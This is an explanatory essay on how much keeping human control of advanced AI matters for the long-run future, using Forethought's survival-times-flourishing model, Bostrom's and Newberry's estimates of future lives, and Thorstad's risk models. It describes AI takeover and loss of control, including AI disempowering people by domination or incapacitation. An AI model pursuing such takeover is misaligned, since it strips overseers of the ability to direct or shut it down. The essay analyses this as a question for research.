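# How much controlling advanced AI affects the long-run value of the future

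## What does it mean to ask how much control of AI matters for the long run?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or do it better than people. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much the long-run future depends on whether people keep control of such systems. Suppose two futures are alike up to 2070, with the same technology, natural resources and population. In both, AI systems carry out nearly all scientific research, run the factories and power grids, and draft most of the laws. People in one future can still give the systems new goals or shut them down, while people in the other have permanently lost that ability. The disagreement is about how much more valuable the future with control is, counting everything that happens afterwards.

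A future in which humans keep control of advanced AI could be worth enormously more than one in which they lose it, if the systems that escape control kill everyone. But those systems might treat people decently, while a dictator might command AI that stays under control. The difference between the two futures might also fade after a few centuries, as the effects of many old wars seem to have done. The size of the future alone therefore doesn't determine how much control matters, and most of the analysis consists of identifying what else does.

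### Control, alignment and takeover

Control here means people's lasting ability to determine what advanced AI does, through the goals they give it or through oversight. This is broader than "AI control", the technical field that develops ways to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their goals. Regulators tend to start with individual AI systems. For example, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

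*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out what people care about. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not the goals involve AI. A society could lose control of its food supply because AI systems disrupted it, even if no AI system gained control of anything. Losing control of an AI system also doesn't necessarily mean losing what people value, and the paper criticizes much of the literature for moving from one to the other without explaining how it would happen. It also treats control as a matter of degree. One group can have control while another has lost it, and people can lose control over small matters while keeping it over large ones. Real outcomes are therefore likely to be more mixed than the two futures above.

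Alignment is different from control. An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers or users intend, and misaligned otherwise. An aligned system can still do great harm if the people directing it want harm, and people may be able to contain a misaligned one through oversight. AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity against people's will. In the philosopher Adam Bales's account, which Chin and colleagues summarise, takeover can disempower people by domination (AI systems exercise power over them), incapacitation (people lose the power to get what they want) or disenfranchisement (AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future). Takeover is the most discussed way of losing control, but people might also hand over their influence gradually, without anyone ever objecting.

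### What would count as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) repeats it. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

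The second half of the definition is important. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live badly. Humanity need not go extinct in this case, and a few people control the technology throughout.

Humans could also lose control of AI without the future losing most of its value. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings were intelligent and could feel. Even AI without feelings might create great numbers of beings with good lives. Showing that AI will take over is therefore not enough to show that the future will lose most of its value, which needs a separate argument.

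### Putting a value on the long run

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad describe longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a stronger version, which holds that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. "Long-run" here means everything after roughly the next century.

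Nobody knows how the long-run future will go, so its value has to be an average over possibilities. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives saved, the same as saving ten for certain. Some people find that equivalence hard to accept when the probabilities are very small.

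The answer also depends on what makes one future better than another, and population ethics offers several views. On the total view, the goodness of a world with respect to welfare is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. More good lives therefore make a better world, and extinction is bad mainly because it prevents future lives. The expected number of those lives is at least 10,000 trillion, on an estimate that Greaves and Tarsney call typical of the lower end. Person-affecting views tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and Greaves notes that their implications for extinction are much less clear. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad at all. People who hold either of these views can still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe, which is one reason the case for controlling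 AI does not depend entirely on the total view.

Caring about long-run value also doesn't require believing that only outcomes matter. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), allows for special obligations to people alive now and for limits on the means one may use. He also thinks the approach works without objective moral facts, because a sceptic can take "a better future" to mean one closer to what they would want after careful reflection.

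### Surviving times flourishing

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essays, expresses these ideas in a simple numerical model. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model measures the value of the future as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. On its scale, 0 is total extinction and 1 is the "best feasible future", which is so good that the chance of anything better is judged to be only 1 in 10,000.

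Either something happens by 2100 that locks the future into a value of about zero, or nothing does. Call the second case surviving. The expected value (EV) of the future is then

EV = P(survive) × EV(if humanity survives) + P(not survive) × EV(if it does not)

The second product nearly vanishes, because "not surviving" means by definition a future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Write S, for Surviving, for the probability in the first product, and F, for Flourishing, for the expected value beside it. What remains is

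EV ≈ S × F

Humanity could survive this century and perish in a later one. Forethought assumes that nothing anyone does now changes the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance scales the value of every option equally and cancels out when one compares them. Strictly, F is the expected value of the future given survival in this century and later ones. Forethought also assumes that F is positive. If the future were bad on balance, raising S would make things worse.

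A product of two numbers grows if either grows. Suppose an action raises S by a small amount ΔS and leaves F alone. The gain is ΔS × F. If the action raises F by ΔF and leaves S alone, the gain is S × ΔF. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which the organisation labels a rough research note, applies this to AI and calls the two gains takeover impact and trajectory impact. Takeover impact comes from making AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future in the cases where people avoid takeover, for instance by preventing a coup that relies on AI. An action that does both gains

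ΔEV = ΔS × F + (S + ΔS) × ΔF

Preventing AI takeover does little good if the future would be poor even without a takeover. Planning for an excellent society likewise achieves little if takeover is nearly certain.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are S = 0.8, an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and F = 0.1, a future one-tenth as good as it could be if we survive. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point, to 0.81, increases the expected value to 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point, to 0.11, increases it to 0.088, a gain of 0.008. Doing both gives 0.0891, a gain of 0.0091, which is slightly more than the two separate gains combined because the better future is also more likely to happen.

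The factor of eight is S divided by F, so it depends on the estimates used for each. At S = 0.65 and F = 0.5, a pair that Forethought also considers reasonable, a point of F is worth only 1.3 times as much as a point of S. At S = 0.99 and F = 0.01, it is worth 99 times as much. If the chance of survival is lower than F, a point of S is worth more than a point of F.

These figures are illustrative. We have no sample of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to calculate a survival rate, and F is even harder to estimate because it requires a judgement about what the best future would contain. MacAskill says the figures are close to his own views. In a reply on the online forum LessWrong, under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he called the 20 per cent risk an illustrative example and put his own estimate a little lower. The calculation also ignores difficulty. Raising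 F by a point may be far harder than raising S by a point, and Forethought's further argument that F deserves about as much work as S has to account for that.

The two Forethought texts define zero value slightly differently. The research note sets zero at the value of the future after AI takeover, whatever that value is. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* sets it at extinction, and grants that on many views a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to leave a value of exactly zero. If the future is worth 0.10 on average without takeover and 0.04 with it, avoiding takeover gains 0.06. A calculation that assumes takeover ends all value would put the gain at 0.10, which is two-thirds too high. On the strict definitions, a takeover that leaves some value like this counts as surviving, and its harm appears as a lower F. Treating takeover impact as ΔS × F is therefore safe only where takeover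 leaves almost nothing of value.

### What the answer turns on

S × F expresses everything as a share of the best feasible future, and so says nothing about how large that future is. With the size put back in, the value of keeping control depends on four quantities:

- how much value is at stake, which depends on how many beings could live, for how long and how well;
- how long an influence lasts, since a change that fades within a few generations touches almost none of that value;
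- how likely loss of control is, which limits how much risk there is to remove;
- how far the outcomes with and without control differ in value.

The question of duration involves lock-in, in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, stays fixed for an extremely long time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) suggests that AI could cause lock-in because an AI system can repeatedly copy itself to new hardware, so it might keep shaping the world in the same way more or less indefinitely.

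As a first approximation, the value of reducing the risk of losing control is the reduction in probability, multiplied by how much better the future is with control and by the chance that the difference lasts. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units, and some action cuts the probability of losing control by one percentage point. If the future would permanently be worth 1,000 units with control and nothing without it, the action would be worth 10 units. Suppose instead that futures with control are better by only 6% of the maximum, and that there is a 50% chance of the difference lasting, counting it as zero if it fades. The action is then worth 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 × 0.5, or 0.3 units. The inputs are made up, but two fairly ordinary doubts, about how much better control makes the future and whether the difference lasts, reduced the value by a factor of more than thirty. Even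 so, 0.3 units may be a great deal if a unit is large enough.

People often confuse the question of whether AI is dangerous with the question of whether the danger is existential. AI could be dangerous in many ways that leave the long-run future intact, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon that kills a million people. For the danger to be existential, there must be a way for the harm to become permanent and destroy most of the future's value. Someone can believe that AI could help cause a million deaths and still think that an existential catastrophe is fantasy.

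The remaining question is whether reducing the danger deserves priority over other uses of the same money and effort. As the Global Priorities Institute points out, answering it requires knowing how far anybody can reduce the risk and what else the effort could achieve, as well as having an accurate account of the risk itself. It also requires a moral judgement. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism separates a claim about the value of our actions from a claim about what we should do, and a person could accept the first while denying the second.

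The case for making control of AI a priority doesn't have to rest on longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute, whose researchers have done much to develop longtermism, says that work on AI's effects is justified "from many moral viewpoints", including ones that place less emphasis on the distant future. Human extinction would kill everyone now alive, and governments already put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death. Forethought uses the US government's figure of about $10 million per life to calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point chance of a disaster that kills them all, even if people not yet born are given no weight.

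## How much value could advanced AI create over the long run?

The largest estimates of the value at stake come from counting how many people could ever live. They multiply how long civilisation lasts by how many people it supports at a time. Advanced AI matters mostly for the second number, because computers might one day run digital minds whose interests would matter morally as ours do. About 100 billion people have lived so far. One cautious estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth is 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives, while an estimate for digital minds spread across the reachable universe is 10⁵².

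### Bostrom's two calculations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes for each century that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. The calculation has three inputs:

- the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars;
- planet-sized computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, given very advanced nanotechnology;
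- simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Dividing the second number by the third gives 10²⁵ minds per star, and multiplying by the number of stars gives 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century. Because this is a rate, it doesn't depend on how long civilisation lasts. Bostrom also gives an estimate without digital minds, in which an average star supports 10¹⁰ biological people and the supercluster supports 10²³. Digital minds therefore raise the estimate by a factor of 10¹⁵. He rejected a published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it was based on technology far beyond anything yet outlined.

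Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimated the total number of lives the future could contain. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. This total requires neither AI nor space travel, and Greaves and Tarsney call the same number typical of the lower end.

The next total includes people living on planets around other stars. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. His assumptions about the reachable universe imply roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ stars, and so about 10³² biological lives. The last total replaces those people with digital minds around every star for five billion years, which gives 10⁵² lives. Space settlement multiplies the Earth figure by 10¹⁶, and digital minds multiply it by another 10²⁰.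 Duration hardly changes between the three totals.

The paper also converts the last total into 10⁷¹ computer operations, which appears to be a slip because it leaves out the number of seconds in a year. Including them gives about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. The correction doesn't change the number of lives. Bostrom offers all these totals as lower bounds on what could exist, not as predictions of what will.

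### Six futures and an average

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use six scenarios from a technical report, Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*:

- on Earth, 10¹⁴ lives, or 10¹⁸ with digital minds;
- across the Solar System, 10²⁷ lives, or 10³⁰ with digital minds;
- across the Milky Way, 10³⁶ lives, or 10⁴⁵ with digital minds.

The Earth figure assumes that humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with about 10 billion people in each century. For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that humanity lasts 2.5 billion years, halfway between one million years and the end of the Sun's main lifetime. The Sun gives out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies the population by the same factor. For digital minds, he assumes that 1 per cent of the sunlight is available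 and that each mind uses about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

The biological Milky Way figure doesn't follow from this method. Newberry multiplies the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. The product should be at least 2 × 10³⁰ lives per century, but he reports 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat it. Over the 2.5 trillion years he allows, the corrected total is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ lives. The mistake makes the future look smaller, so it doesn't weaken their argument, but it exaggerates how much digital minds add. The uncorrected totals imply that digital minds multiply the galaxy's population by a billion, while the corrected capacity implies a factor of about 5,000.

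That is still very far from the factor of 10¹⁵ in Bostrom's 2003 paper, mainly because Bostrom and Newberry disagree about how many biological people there could be. Bostrom allows 10 billion per star, while Newberry imagines habitats throughout the Solar System that use all the Sun's power. Their estimates for digital minds are much closer, at 10²⁵ per star for Bostrom and 10²³ for Newberry, and Newberry's 1 per cent limit explains the difference. How much digital minds add therefore depends largely on how many biological people one thinks could live without them.

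Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of future lives across scenarios, so a small chance of an enormous future can dominate the average. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01 per cent chance of the biological Milky Way scenario, even at the uncorrected figure, adds 10³² lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, which they think any reasonable estimate must reach. Because some readers will distrust a number that comes from remote possibilities, they also use two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, is equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System without digital minds. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves out space and digital minds. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴, but from a 0.1 per cent chance that 10 billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years.

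Only some of these estimates depend on advanced AI. The Earth figures require only that humanity survives. Space settlement might be possible without AI, but AI would make it much easier. Newberry's case for settlement begins with probes that people launched in the 1970s. Bostrom imagines automated probes that copy themselves, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that digital beings are easier to keep alive on long voyages than biological ones. The digital figures require either emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains, or AI systems that matter morally. Newberry considers digital people less likely than AI that matches humans at every task, because a system could do all our work without being a person in the moral sense.

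The Doomsday Argument is a purely statistical objection to expecting a very large future population. If 100 billion people have been born so far and we are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of births, there is a 90 per cent chance that we are not in the first tenth, in which case fewer than a trillion people will ever live. Newberry replies that this reasoning is disputed. On one rival principle, our existence is evidence that many people exist, which exactly cancels the argument. He adds that the Doomsday Argument gives only a starting estimate, which evidence about physics and biology can change.

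### What the numbers are worth

Turning a count of lives into a measure of value requires a moral theory. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from Forethought, says that *Astronomical Waste* was mainly about a risk-neutral utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare. It also says that many other moral views support strong longtermism. That may be true, but the size of the stakes varies greatly between these views.

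The table gives rough figures for how much better each of two futures is than everyone dying today, in units of one good life lasting a century. In the first, 10 billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years, for a total of 10¹⁴ lives. In the second, people stay on Earth for 5,000 years and digital people then fill the Solar System, for a total of 10³⁰ lives. In both, one life in a hundred is as bad as the others are good. The ceiling, the discount rate and the weight on suffering are made up for illustration.

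| View | People stay on Earth | Digital people fill the Solar System |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total view | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |
| Value levels off at a ceiling of 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Only people alive today count | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Future welfare discounted by 1% a year | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Suffering counts 200 times as much as happiness | −10¹⁴ | −10³⁰ |

On the total view, the second future is 10¹⁶ times as good as the first. With a ceiling on value, it is 11 times as good. (The ceiling row uses the formula 10¹⁵ × N / (N + 10¹⁵), where N is the number of lives.) If value rose with the logarithm of the population, the ratio would be 30 to 14, or about two. Bostrom accepts that some goods, such as diversity, may grow more slowly than population, but he thinks the loss is still huge as long as one significant part of what matters grows in proportion to population. But suppose that half the value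 of the best future comes from knowledge and art, which people could achieve in full on Earth, and half comes from the number of lives. A future on Earth would then have about half of all the value possible, so the larger future would be better, but the smaller one would be far from worthless.

Extinction is still a very great loss under the ceiling, because the first 10¹⁴ lives keep most of their value. This is partly why Greaves and MacAskill believe that risk aversion strengthens their case. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a curve that flattens in the same way, and the actions Greaves and MacAskill favour reduce the chance of catastrophe.

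Person-affecting views, on which creating happy people is no benefit, change the answer more. If everyone died today, the loss would be only the remaining years of those now alive. At perhaps 40 years each for eight billion people, that is about 3 × 10⁹ century-long lives, the figure in the table. But Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. If everyone now alive had a 1 per cent chance of living another billion years, the expected gain would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ century-long lives, more than the whole Earth future is worth on the total view. This assumes that an extra year is as valuable after millions of years as it is now. Bostrom wasn't sure about that, and observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.

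Greaves and MacAskill emphasise that losing control of AI also differs from ordinary extinction on these views, because a large population may exist either way. Different people would exist in the two futures, so no particular person would be worse off. "Wide" person-affecting views deal with this by pairing people across the two futures and comparing their welfare. On such a view, the loss is enormous if 10¹⁸ beings live badly under one AI system when a different 10¹⁸ would have lived well under another. "Narrow" views hold that the two futures can't be compared, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as a reason to reject those views. The argument works only if the lives of the beings under AI rule matter morally.

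Discounting in the table means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, a steady stream of welfare lasting a million years is worth about as much as an undiscounted century of it. The digital population begins 5,000 years from now, so discounting reduces its 10³⁰ lives to the equivalent of about 25. If AI let digital people fill the Solar System in 1,000 years instead, the discounted total would still be the equivalent of about 5 × 10¹⁸ lives. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest discount rate defeats their argument, while Bostrom wrote that his could survive some discounting.

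Greaves and colleagues illustrate the case against discounting welfare with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred years. Most people would save the two. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the two later victims together count for only 0.82 as much as the earlier one, so the discounter has to save the one. Greaves and MacAskill report that nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists disagree more. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent endorsed a zero rate.

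In the last row of the table, the value of the future becomes negative. If suffering counts 200 times as much as happiness, one bad life in a hundred outweighs the other 99, and a larger future is worse. The stakes remain just as high, because halving the share of bad lives in the digital future would do almost as much good as preventing that future entirely. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that someone who expects the future to be bad on balance has no reason to prevent extinction, but has a strong reason to improve what AI systems do if civilisation continues.

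Some reasons to care about the future don't depend on how many people will live in it. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who treats humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art and the hope of a more just society. Losing that project would be terrible whether 10¹⁴ or 10³⁰ people were still to take part in it.

### If someone else would use the stars

All these totals count everything that happens in the region we might settle as humanity's doing. But our contribution is only the difference our existence makes, because if we disappeared, another species might evolve intelligence on Earth, or aliens might arrive and use the same resources. Forethought thinks another civilisation would more likely than not develop on Earth if only humans died out, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. Bostrom is more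 doubtful about a successor on Earth, particularly if the catastrophe also killed the great apes, and he warns that a new intelligent species might not have the qualities we value.

In the Forethought supplement that introduced the S × F model, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell adjust F, the expected value of the future if we survive as a share of the best feasible future, to allow for aliens:

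F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

Here f is the expected value of our future and f* is the value of the best feasible future, both before accounting for aliens. If we didn't exist, aliens would use, on average, a fraction A of the resources we would have used. The formula assumes that the two civilisations split evenly the resources they both want, that they use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources.

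Suppose f* is 1, f is 0.1 and A is 0.5. Without aliens, F is 0.1. With them, the term fA/2 is 0.025, so F is 0.075 / 0.975, or about 0.077. A quarter of the value we expected to add would have existed without us. The gap between the expected future and the best one is still 0.9, because 0.025 is subtracted from both. Aliens therefore reduce the value of surviving but not the value of improving the future.

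The term fA/2 is the value aliens would create with half of the disputed resources. On a literal reading of the assumptions, this fits a world where worthless AI has taken over Earth and competes with aliens for the stars. If Earth were empty, aliens would have all the disputed resources, so the term would be fA and F would fall to about 0.053. Takeover by such an AI could then be worse than extinction, because the AI would spread into places where aliens would have lived well. The supplement notes this problem and suggests using the AI takeover outcome as the baseline when estimating how much good it does to prevent a takeover.

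### The cost of never building it

If advanced AI could make the future so much larger, a world that never builds it might lose nearly as much as one that goes extinct. Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops technology close to the best possible. He says this could happen, for example, if a stable world government blocked further progress. A permanent ban on advanced AI could also cause permanent stagnation if people cannot reach that level of technology without advanced AI.

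The strength of this argument depends on which moral view in the table one accepts. Suppose a future with advanced AI under control is worth 1, a future in which control is lost is worth 0, and a future in which AI is never built is worth s. Building AI then has the higher expected value if the chance of keeping control exceeds s. If the table's two futures represent controlled AI and no AI, s is 10⁻¹⁶ on the total view, so almost any chance of keeping control would justify building AI. With the ceiling on value, the chance must exceed about 9 per cent. If value rises with the logarithm of the population, it must exceed 47 per cent.

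The argument also depends on people being unable to achieve most of the value in some other way. Newberry estimates that settling the Solar System would allow 10²⁷ biological human lives, a thousandth of the digital total. If people could settle it without advanced AI, s would be 0.001 on the total view, ten trillion times the earlier figure.

Building AI late would lose far less value than never building it. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" on this scale, and he expects that the longer the period considered, the less likely a plateau in technology is to last throughout it. A pause of a few decades while researchers work out how to control AI would therefore lose almost none of the value, unless the pause became permanent.

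Finally, someone has to be there to enjoy the benefits. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without conscious experience replace people, leaving a civilisation that is immensely rich but has no one to experience it. Building AI of that kind could lose as much value as never building AI.

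## Does the value of control grow with the value at stake?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe is often not worth an enormous amount, even if 10³⁰ future lives are at stake. Escaping one catastrophe lets civilisation continue only until the next one, so the value of escaping it depends on how long civilisation is likely to last afterwards. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, a very long future is so improbable that its size adds little to that value.

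Thorstad replies to people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad finds that the first belief usually undermines the second. He accepts expected value reasoning and allows the total view so that his argument works on his opponents' terms. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so his models, when applied to AI, describe a takeover that leaves nothing of value.

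### The same risk in every century

The starting point is a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same chance of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so this century contributes v(1 − r), the next contributes v(1 − r)², and so on for ever. The whole future is then worth

V = v(1 − r) / r

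At a risk of 20 per cent per century, that comes to 4v, or the value of four centuries like ours. At 0.1 per cent, it comes to 999v.

An action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. It adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

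The risk cancels out, so a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, the cut adds only 0.02 points, but survival is worth 500v. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v.

The value of a century of life for billions of people, v, is still large. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of v, or about a hundredth of a life if 10 billion people live in a century. With r at 20 per cent, the same action reduces the chance of extinction by 2 × 10⁻¹³, which the usual calculation would multiply by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to get 2,000 lives. Thorstad remarks that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than an action worth a hundredth of a life.

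One might object that halving a large risk is harder than halving a small one, so a fair comparison should use percentage points. If f is the amount subtracted from the risk, the gain becomes fv/r. Going from 20 to 19 per cent is then worth 0.05v, while going from 2 to 1 per cent is worth 0.5v. On this measure, a given reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. The gain is still at most v, because the reduction cannot exceed the risk itself.

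### Growing value and lasting protection

Thorstad lets value grow over time, because future centuries may be much better than ours or contain many more people. Under linear growth, the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one, and the gain from cutting this century's risk is fv/r. Under quadratic growth, the Nth century is worth N² times as much, and the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix adds cubic growth, which would fit a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a fixed speed. The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk.

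| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing the risk is worth more, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, the same proportional reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2 per cent as at 20 per cent. This is because the most valuable centuries come late, and a high risk makes it unlikely that anyone will reach them.

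Exponential growth would overturn this pattern. With r at 20 per cent, the total becomes infinite if each century is at least 1.25 times as good as the one before, which requires growth of only about 0.22 per cent a year. Thorstad thinks such growth can't continue indefinitely. If income per person kept rising by 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. A person's welfare also rises much more slowly than their income.

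The action might instead protect later centuries as well as this one. Abolishing all risk for N centuries adds Nv under constant value, so an institution that worked perfectly for 300 years would be worth 3v. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20 per cent, permanently cutting it by 10 per cent raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v. Permanently cutting it by 90 per cent raises the value to 49v, a gain of 45v, which is large but hardly astronomical. Thorstad doubts that anything done today could affect risk so strongly for so long.

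### When the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high now don't expect it to stay high. On the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a dangerous period. Let the danger last N centuries at a risk of r each, after which the risk drops to q for ever. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

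fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds fv. The rest is the benefit from reaching safety. For the action to bring that about, it must prevent extinction this century, which has probability fr, and humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The safe future is worth v(1 − q)/q. With r at 20 per cent and a 10 per cent cut, Thorstad gets these values:

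| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(His text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 16.)

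Reducing a danger now is very valuable only if the danger is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have.

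Thorstad also doubts that later risk will be so low. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. Even a single world government would represent at most about twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population. That might make governments care up to twenty times as much about extinction, which he thinks is far too little.

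Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, people gain less and less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety, and risk eventually falls towards zero. But in that model consumption causes the risk, while most people worried about AI or engineered diseases blame new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends its resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI system that had taken over the Earth.

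### A danger that lasts one century

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. He says the questions involved are too difficult for one paper. Yet the people most worried about losing control of AI often expect something like this, a single transition to advanced AI that goes well or badly within a few decades.

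Thorstad's formula covers that case, although he doesn't work it out. The calculation here is therefore not his, but it uses his model with N set to 1. The gain is frv during this century plus frv(1 − q)/q afterwards, and the two add up to

frv / q

The action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, and surviving is worth v/q, so the action is worth fr × v/q. In the model with constant risk, q equals r, and this simplifies to fv. If the danger is confined to this century, q and r can differ.

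If f is 10 per cent and r is 20 per cent, the gain is still 0.1v when later risk stays at 20 per cent. It is 2v if later risk falls to 1 per cent, 20v if it falls to 0.1 per cent, and 200v if it falls to 0.01 per cent. At 0.01 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years.

If risk falls sharply after this century, higher present risk makes control more valuable. With later risk at 0.01 per cent, the same 10 per cent cut is worth 10v if this century's risk is 1 per cent, 200v if it is 20 per cent and 500v if it is 50 per cent. This reverses Thorstad's result. In the constant-risk model, r is both this century's risk and the risk in every later century, so raising it makes acting more urgent but also shortens the future. Here, raising present risk has only the first effect, because later risk stays at 0.01 per cent. Each percentage point of risk removed, however,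 is worth 0.01v/q, or 100v in this example, whether the risk starts at 2 per cent or 50.

The reversal weakens as the dangerous period gets longer. Ignoring the small benefit during the period itself, a proportional cut in risk is most valuable when r, the risk per century, equals 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts two centuries, the action becomes more valuable as risk rises to 50 per cent per century. If it lasts ten, the action becomes less valuable as risk rises above 10 per cent, because humanity will probably not survive the other nine.

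Adding growth makes the difference far larger. In the model with quadratic growth, a 10 per cent cut was worth 4.5v at a constant risk of 20 per cent. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, the same cut is worth about 40 billion v. The value of control can therefore grow with the value at stake, provided that humanity would be very safe after keeping control. Whether advanced AI would make humanity that safe is an empirical question. As with S × F, the gain is smaller if a takeover would leave some of the future's value intact.

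### Cumulative risk and background risk

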